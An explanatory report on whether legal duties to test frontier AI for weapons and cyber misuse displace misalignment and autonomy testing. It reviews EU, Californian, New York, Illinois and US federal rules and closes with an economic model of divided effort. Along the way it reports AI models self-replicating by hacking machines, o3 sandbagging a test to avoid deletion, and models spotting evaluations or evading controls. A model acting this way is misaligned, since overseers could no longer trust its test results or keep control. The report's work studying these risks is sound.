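# Do Legally Required Misuse Tests Displace Testing for Misalignment and Autonomy in AI Models?

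## What the two kinds of testing are and what displacement would mean

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, usually before release. Some tests measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Others examine whether the model itself deceives its users and what it could do with nobody directing it. Companies began both kinds of testing voluntarily. Governments have since started to impose mandates, meaning legal duties backed by penalties, and some of these focus on misuse by people. The worry is that developers will respond by moving money, staff and public reporting toward the tests the law requires and away from the others. This is called displacement, or crowding out.

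### Misuse, misalignment and autonomy evaluations

A misuse evaluation tests how much a model could help a person who wants to cause harm. Much of this work concerns weapons uplift, which is how much more able someone is to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons with a model than with other tools. The comparison is essential because an attacker without a model could still use a search engine.

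*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little lab experience, had eight weeks of sessions with no teacher and no written protocols. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. The tasks together imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised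 success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on its main outcome, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

Computer-based tests have shown larger effects than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had non-experts write protocols for recovering a virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model than with the internet alone. The laboratory trial is a better guide to what a novice could actually do, but it is much slower. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that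 uplift studies need human subjects and are hard to fit into the testing period before a release.

Even a study that stops at written plans can be very large. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's test of an unreleased model. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 suitable non-experts, and 67 specialists graded the non-experts' attack plans. The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before releasing it more widely.

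A misalignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against its developer's or user's intentions, for example by deceiving, sabotaging or seeking power. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden sabotage. They gave four models (three of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5) a simulated job as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the human users and simulated the software tools' responses. The assignments involved monitoring or changing an AI model, sometimes the one being tested. One was to produce training data that would make a model less prone to self-preservation. Each assignment gave the model chances to do the work badly on purpose. An automated grader flagged suspicious transcripts, and all the flagged transcripts in the sample that people read were false alarms. Two of the Claude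 models often refused the work, but they did so openly.

A clean result like this is still weak evidence. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and in 36.3% with it. The figures for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught, and their scenarios would not detect this.

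An autonomy evaluation tests what a model can do without human direction, such as complete long tasks, copy itself or do AI research. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested copying in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave a model control of one computer and told it to break into a second, steal the login details, copy across a set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with the software to run them, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the success rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

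The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. Qwen models could copy themselves, and one of them spread through three more machines in under three hours after a single prompt. The targets were easy, each with a single common weakness and no defensive software. An agent on the open internet would also have to find vulnerable machines with suitable chips, and Air and colleagues did not test whether the models could do this.

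### Capability and propensity

The 81% figure measures capability, or what a model can do, while the sabotage test measures propensity, or what a model tends to do. Air and colleagues told their models to replicate, so their result doesn't show whether any model would try it unprompted. UK AISI tracks the same skill through component tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but the institute found no evidence over that period of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

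A tester also can't work out a model's propensity from its capability score. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools and were under pressure to finish a task, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity.

Misuse and autonomy evaluations mostly measure capability. In misuse, the harmful intent comes from the user, so the model's own tendencies matter less, apart from its readiness to refuse. Misalignment evaluations measure propensity, meaning what the model tends to do. Loss of control is the legal and policy term for a model operating outside its developer's ability to direct or stop it, and it involves both capability and propensity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for it: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that offers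 the opportunity. A developer that ran only capability tests would check only the first condition.

Misuse testing also depends partly on misalignment testing, because a model that deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging, can hide a dangerous skill from the people measuring it. O'Brien describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model chemistry questions along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would face deletion. The model worked out the right answers but then submitted a failing score. If this happened in a real weapons test, the developer would have met its duty to test but underestimated what the model could do. A developer that wants accurate misuse results therefore has a reason to keep funding misalignment work, regardless of what the law requires.

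Propensity testing is newer than capability testing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluation has focused mostly on capabilities and attributes the slower progress on propensities to the lack of a proper formal model for them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, contains a single propensity assessment, a test of honesty, which it describes as an initial step. Displacement is therefore harder to establish, because a thin section on misalignment might result from a legal mandate or might equally result from the field not yet having settled how to measure misalignment.

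### Why cyber tests straddle the line

Tests of hacking ability are hard to classify as one kind or the other. A criminal could use a model that can find and exploit a weakness in a server, and the same skill would let a model acting alone seize computing power or escape the machine it runs on. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants, discusses cyberattacks as a form of misuse and also lists them among the capabilities that could undermine human control.

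The replication experiment is also relevant to both misuse and misalignment. Air and colleagues discuss people who release self-copying AI agents on purpose and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals. That seems right for now, because deliberate release requires neither a misaligned model nor the theft of a company's weights. But a tester would run the same experiment for either threat.

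This affects how tests are counted. In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyberattack simulations from start to finish. That result is evidence about both misuse and autonomy, so counting it under only one would understate how much testing the other gets. A law requiring only cyber misuse tests would also incidentally produce some autonomy testing. It would produce very little misalignment testing, because hacking exercises measure how well a model attacks when instructed to. If displacement happens, it should show first in tests of propensity.

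### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders learn most of what they know about testing from safety frameworks, system cards and outside evaluators. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model crosses one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, and O'Brien notes that all three tie decisions about deployment, safeguards and monitoring to such thresholds. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators, which test developers' models, are either government institutes, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or independent organisations, such as Apollo Research and METR. These evaluators see only what developers let them see, and O'Brien judges that they currently lack the time and access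 for rigorous work.

### The four parts of the displacement claim

Displacement means less testing for misalignment or autonomy than there would have been without a mandate to test for misuse. The claim that such mandates cause displacement has four parts, each of which could be false.

1. The law covers only misuse. If its legal categories include loss of control as well, a developer cannot comply by running weapons and cyber tests alone.
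2. The law makes developers do more misuse testing than they already did. A company that was running large uplift studies before the mandate may only have to change its paperwork.
3. The resources are scarce, and both kinds of testing draw on them.
4. Misalignment or autonomy testing falls as a result.

The third part is the least obvious, and the case for displacement depends heavily on it, as do economists' formal models of divided effort. The trial by Hong and colleagues needed a biosafety laboratory and 153 novices. The sabotage study needed engineers who could build a simulated workplace realistic enough to fool a model. Few people could do both jobs, and a developer can hire contractors for the biology. Four of the people behind the Amazon study, for example, belong to an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. The two kinds of testing are more likely to compete for computing power, engineers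 skilled at getting the best performance out of a model, and time between finishing a model and releasing it, which is a matter of weeks. Money is the most general shared resource, but a company that can raise more may not have to cut one kind of testing to fund the other.

A decline in misalignment testing counts as displacement only if the legal requirement to test for misuse caused it. Misalignment testing could also shrink because of commercial pressure to release sooner, or because researchers lose faith in tests that models can recognise. A decline for either of those reasons would be bad, but repealing or widening the mandate would not fix it.

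### Share, amount and the missing comparison

Suppose a developer runs 10 misuse tests and 10 misalignment tests a year, and after a law requires misuse testing, it runs 30 misuse tests and 15 misalignment tests. It now runs five more misalignment tests than before, even though their share of the total has fallen from a half to a third. We should expect that share to fall when a law adds misuse tests, so the fall alone does not show displacement.

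The rise from 10 to 15 could still involve displacement, because the definition compares the amount of testing with what would have happened without the law. If growing concern about misalignment would have raised the number to 20, the mandate has displaced five tests. If the number would have stayed at 10, there was no displacement, and the mandate may have helped, perhaps by giving safety teams more standing inside the company. Since no one can observe what would have happened without the law, the best available substitute is to compare the same developer before and after the mandate, or developers the mandate covers with those it does not.

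Counting tests is a crude way to measure displacement, because an eight-week laboratory trial and an afternoon's multiple-choice quiz each count as one test. Changes in budgets (including computing power), staffing and disclosure are more informative, though they need not move together. A developer could keep its misalignment team at full strength but publish only on the topics the law names, or it could publish twice as many pages about the same amount of work. Disclosure is by far the easiest of the three to observe and the least reliable guide to the other two. It also matters in its own right, because outsiders cannot check misalignment testing that a company keeps to itself.

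## What the laws require developers to test

Four laws bind the largest developers now or will do so from January 2027: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. All four cover loss of control, although people who fear displacement usually assume that the law requires little beyond tests for misuse. The US federal government's newest testing programme measures only hacking ability and is formally voluntary.

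The EU requires developers to evaluate their models. The three states require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise the results, but let the developer choose the tests. A state law can therefore cover loss of control and still lead to very little testing for it.

### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, poses such a risk. According to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

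These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

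The Act is vague about what counts as assessing a systemic risk, so the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to clarify it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act. A developer who doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way. CSET reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported the Code and that Meta refused to sign.

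The part of the Code that matters here is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the official text. Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

- **CBRN:** the model enables attacks or accidents of this kind, for example by making weapons much easier to build.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
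- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The entry on loss of control lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, power-seeking, self-replication and models that build or improve other models. It therefore covers the risks that both misalignment and autonomy evaluations examine. A developer that has not signed the Code would also struggle to argue that the Act ignores these risks, because Recital 110 mentions problems of control, alignment with human intent and models that copy themselves. The recital guides interpretation of the Act but creates no duties of its own.

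Signatories must assess each of the four risks in the same way before release. They write scenarios for how the harm could happen, collect outside evidence, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and compare the result with limits they set in advance. The evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unpredicted behaviour. A signatory that skipped loss of control would break its commitments, even if its tests for weapons risks were excellent.

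Propensities are also in the Code. When signatories identify risks, they have to consider where those risks come from, and the Code's list of sources includes:

- misalignment with human intent
- harmful resistance to having goals changed
- collusion with other AI systems
- "lawlessness", meaning action without reasonable regard for legal duties.

Signatories must describe the model's propensities in the report they send to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They must also use testing methods that minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. This duty also covers weapons and cyber tests, so developers have a legal as well as a practical reason to keep some misalignment expertise.

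The Code is unusually specific about the resources for testing. Evaluation teams need relevant qualifications, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing time for most risks and methods. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. These requirements apply equally to loss of control and weapons risks, so they limit how far misuse tests could displace tests for loss of control. A developer that far exceeds the minimum requirements could still cut back to them.

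Outsiders would have trouble seeing such a cut. The AI Office receives all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny.

### California

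California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is built around a definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

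- providing "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Only the weapons item is plainly about misuse. The cyberattack item applies only when there is no human oversight, so it covers both an agent that attacks a hospital on its own initiative and one that a criminal releases and leaves alone. It seems not to cover a criminal who directs the model through every step. Read literally, SB 53 covers hacking by unsupervised models more fully than hacking by people who use models as tools. A law concerned only with misuse would probably do close to the opposite.

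The thresholds for all three are high. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), from a US think tank on data policy, describes the 50-casualty figure and the phrase "expert-level assistance" as demanding standards. SB 53 also excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form. For weapons, a developer therefore has to consider uplift as well as what the model knows.

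SB 53 does not prescribe any test. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, and the security of model weights. The framework must also describe how the developer manages risks from using its own models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can include in a system card.

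A framework with nothing on loss of control would probably not comply. But a developer could comply by writing a short, undemanding passage on the subject and following it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. They think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is more critical in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

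Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Violations include failing to follow one's own framework, as OpenAI was accused of doing in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

This offence gives developers a reason to keep their testing promises vague. A developer that promises a detailed set of sabotage tests can be fined for skipping one. It faces much less risk if it promises only to "consider" misalignment. The same incentive applies to weapons tests, but vagueness is easier to defend for misalignment because researchers haven't agreed on how to test for it.

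SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or injury
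- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is sensible because a developer that had to report every lie its testers provoked would have a reason to run fewer such tests. A developer could still have to report deception that turned up unexpectedly during, say, a coding test.

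The other categories leave out many incidents. For example, if a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, but hurts nobody and does only modest damage, SB 53 requires a report only if the model also deceived its developer in the way described. The EU's Code is stricter. It requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is injured, and such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

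Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A company may use a model for months to write code or do research before selling it, so this is one of the few legal requirements that could reveal misalignment before release. The summaries go only to officials and are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual report that the office must produce from January 2027 is about incidents. The public would therefore be unlikely to learn from either source that a developer had halved its internal misalignment testing.

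### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including evasion of control. The differences are in supervision.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under the amending bill before the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

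The bill also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider requiring further reports or publications that would help safety and transparency. This could be New York's most important difference, because officials could ask for more information about misalignment testing without a new statute.

Other changes are smaller. A New York developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California developer's need only describe how it "approaches" each one. The office must approve any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs, so the office has its own source of funds. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

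Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say the law's main innovation is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, according to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the penalties match New York's.

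The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets out the auditor's task. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

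This is an audit of the company's compliance, and it need not involve a new test of any model. An auditor could truthfully approve a developer whose section on misalignment was very thin, as long as the developer had followed it. The audits could still provide useful evidence on displacement, though no report is due before 2028. If a developer promised misalignment tests and then moved the staff to other work, an outside auditor with access to its files could find this out, and a version of the findings would be public.

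### US federal practice

The federal government's approach comes much closer to testing only for misuse. Its central text is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

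Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Much of the rest of the order concerns defending government and private computer systems. The order contains no test for biological weapons, misalignment or loss of control. A section on crime mentions AI agents, but only as tools that people use to break into computers.

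Officials finished the framework for these tests in early August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that it would measure offensive hacking ability and that the government was inviting companies to take part. The break-ins didn't prompt the programme, because the order had already set its deadline in June. The more troubling question that summer was whether a model would hack somebody its operator never meant to attack, and the break-ins don't appear to have widened the programme to cover it.

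Outsiders can't check the framework's details. The administration had not released it by October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the points that were still unclear.

The order calls the framework voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Several commentators think the framework is less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that the order set up an involuntary system of prior approval. It notes that in June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Fable model over security fears and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request.

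Other accounts support the factual part of this argument. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the Fable episode as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners and a possible preview of how federal regulation will work. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE, reports that OpenAI, under pressure, limited its release to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

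The legal case on the other side is strong. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the order relies on no statute that would allow compulsory licensing. The president can't create a licensing system without such a statute, and the analysis predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt.

Both sides can be right, because a company with no legal duty to submit its model may still have good reason to fear refusing. The government has shown that it can restrict a model by other means. The framework could therefore affect budgets as a mandate would. A developer whose release date depends on the goodwill of security officials will want its cyber results ready on time, and nobody in the process is asking for its sabotage tests.

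The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that provided for testing before and after release. When the department renamed the institute in June 2025, it gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks CAISI would focus on. This focus is broader than the executive order's, but all the examples are forms of misuse.

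The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, whereas the state laws do not make testing compulsory. The bill is also much wider in scope, covering loss-of-control scenarios and scheming by models as well as weaponisation.

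The senators' bill, the EU's Code and California's law all included loss of control before the summer 2026 incidents, because their drafters were responding to expert warnings. Officials therefore chose a narrow federal approach when the risk was already known.

### Can a regulator enforce a duty to test for loss of control?

Required misuse tests could still displace testing for misalignment and autonomy, even though most of these laws cover loss of control. Hacking tests and weapons studies produce scores that a regulator can compare across models, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer or resist being shut down. A regulator can more easily prove that a developer skipped a standard hacking test than that its sabotage tests were unconvincing. Developers who expect this may put more effort into misuse tests, where a failure to comply would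 be more obvious.

The wording of the EU's Code partly supports this objection. For each of the four specified risks, signatories must set measurable risk tiers defined by the model's capabilities. Including propensities is optional. The evaluations must assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a developer's lawyers could argue that "and/or" allows it to test capabilities alone.

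The Code's exemptions have a similar imbalance. A developer can avoid some work, including outside evaluation, if it shows that a new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. It must run benchmarks and find that the new model is no more capable, but for propensities it only has to be unaware of any difference that would materially increase the risk. A developer that did little propensity testing could easily meet this second condition, because it would be less likely to find such a difference.

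The state laws also emphasize capabilities. Developers must describe thresholds for whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and this requirement doesn't mention the model's tendencies.

If the objection is right, misalignment testing will suffer more than autonomy testing. A developer could build its loss-of-control tier around an autonomy score, such as a success rate at self-replication, but misalignment evaluations have no equivalent score.

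The Code also contains some protection against this reading. Signatories agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and to take precautions where the science is incomplete. A developer that tested only capabilities would struggle to explain how it had assessed a risk that the Code itself attributes to misalignment and deception. Signatories must also use state-of-the-art methods, so if researchers develop a convincing test for sabotage, signatories can't keep using an older one just because it is cheaper.

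Much will depend on who reads the reports. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit far more aggressively. A small team with urgent deadlines will tend to check what is easy to check. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, too short to show which failures it will pursue.

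### Where the misuse-only premise holds

The table sets out what each regime covers. In the three state laws, the cyber category is limited to attacks without meaningful human oversight.

| Regime | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Must developers test? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, including misalignment | Yes | Yes | Act binding, Code voluntary; Commission enforces since August 2026 |
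| California SB 53 | Yes | Unsupervised attacks | Yes | No | Must publish and follow own framework | Binding since January 2026; Attorney General enforces |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Unsupervised attacks | Yes | No | Must publish and follow own framework | Binding from January 2027; Attorney General and new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Unsupervised attacks | Yes | No | Must publish and follow own framework; yearly audit from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027, with some duties from 2028; Attorney General enforces |
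| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Yes | No | No | No, testing is voluntary | No penalties in the text; critics call it compulsory in practice |
| CAISI agreements | Yes | Yes | Not a stated focus | No | No, testing is voluntary | None |

Every mandate in the table covers more than misuse. A developer can't satisfy the EU's Code with weapons and cyber tests alone, and a framework that ignored evasion of control wouldn't meet the requirements in any of the three states. The simple form of the claim that legally required misuse tests displace other testing assumes that the law requires only misuse tests, so none of these mandates supports it.

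The premise holds for the federal executive order and largely for CAISI's stated priorities. Neither legally requires testing, so the worry applies there only to the extent that companies feel unable to refuse. That feeling is reasonable after the events of June 2026, and the pressure is specifically toward cyber tests.

A weaker version of the worry also applies where there are mandates. The EU's Code requires loss-of-control testing but ties its thresholds to capabilities, and the states let developers decide how much testing to promise. A company could comply everywhere with solid autonomy tests and a modest amount of misalignment work. Whether companies do this depends on what they gain by it, which can't be determined from the legal texts.

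## The economic argument and studies of narrow mandates in other fields

When an organisation has several jobs to do and outsiders check only some of them, the unchecked jobs tend to suffer. Economists have worked out when this should happen, and other researchers have measured it in schools and doctors' surgeries. In theory, a mandate for misuse tests could reduce misalignment testing, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending mainly on how much the two kinds of testing compete for the same resources. In other fields where researchers have good measurements, unchecked work suffered modestly.

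### The multitask model

The standard account comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them, and the worker decides how to divide limited effort among them. A bonus for a measurable task makes the worker try harder at it, but it also means that every hour spent on other tasks is an hour the worker could have spent earning the bonus.

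Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

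A homeowner has the same problem with a builder. Finishing on time is easy to measure, while courtesy and attention to detail are not. Suppose the job is worthless without some careful work, and speed and care compete for the builder's effort. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all of that effort into speed, so the best contract pays a flat fee.

The builder's case is extreme because it assumes that an hour of one task perfectly substitutes for an hour of another. It also assumes that people do some good work without a bonus. AI companies fit the second assumption reasonably well, since they began both kinds of testing before any law required it.

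In the more general version, the right reward depends on how the tasks interact in the worker's costs. Two tasks are substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder to do, and complements if it makes the other easier. If the employer can measure the rewarded task exactly, the best reward per unit is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more work on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. With substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for the measured task is less than the task is worth. That reward can even be negative, in which case the employer should discourage a useful task to protect a more valuable one. With complements, C₁₂ is negative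 and the employer should reward the measured task more than its own value would justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy: design jobs around what the employer can measure. One worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives. An AI company could similarly give misalignment testing its own staff and budget, so that a legal deadline for weapons tests wouldn't pull people away from it. The separation would be only partial, because both teams would still need computing power and access to the same unreleased model.

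Their theory is about pay, whereas AI laws set minimum duties. A penalty for missing a minimum works like a very large bonus for every unit up to the minimum and no bonus for anything beyond it. The point about divided effort still holds, but the calculation of how much other work a minimum displaces is slightly different.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs x misuse tests and y misalignment tests. Each test is worth b to the developer, for instance because it prevents an embarrassing accident. The total cost is

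½x² + ½y² + kxy

The squared terms mean that each extra test of one kind costs more than the last. The final term captures the interaction between the two kinds of testing, which compete for resources if k is positive and lower each other's costs if k is negative.

Without a law, the developer adds tests of each kind until the next one costs as much as it is worth. This happens when b = x + ky and b = y + kx, so the developer runs b ÷ (1 + k) tests of each kind.

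A mandate sets a floor, F, on misuse tests. If F is higher than the number the developer would have chosen anyway, the floor binds, and x equals F. The developer then chooses the best y it can, which is

y = b − kF

Once the floor binds, each extra misuse test the law requires displaces k misalignment tests. The table shows some cases with b = 10.

| k | Tests of each kind before the mandate | Floor on misuse tests | Misalignment tests after the mandate |
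|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 12.5 | 15 | 13 |

Displacement occurs only in the top row. In the second row, the developer already runs more misuse tests than the law requires, so the mandate changes nothing. When k is zero, the developer runs more misuse tests and the same number of misalignment tests. In the bottom row, the mandate increases misalignment testing.

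Even in the top row, total testing rises from 13.33 to 14, because the mandate adds 1.33 misuse tests and removes 0.67 misalignment tests. Leaving the developer's own costs aside, the public loses only if a misalignment test is worth more than twice as much as a misuse test. This agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, which for these costs becomes α = B₁ − kB₂, meaning that the reward for a misuse test should equal its value minus the value of the misalignment testing it displaces.

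A growing budget makes the displacement smaller and harder to see. If k stays at 0.5 and the floor at 8, but b rises to 11 in the same year because the company has become more worried about both kinds of risk, misalignment tests rise from 6.67 to 7. Anyone comparing the two years would see progress, but without the floor the number would have risen to 7.33. If b rises to 12, the developer would choose 8 tests of each kind even without the floor, so the floor displaces nothing.

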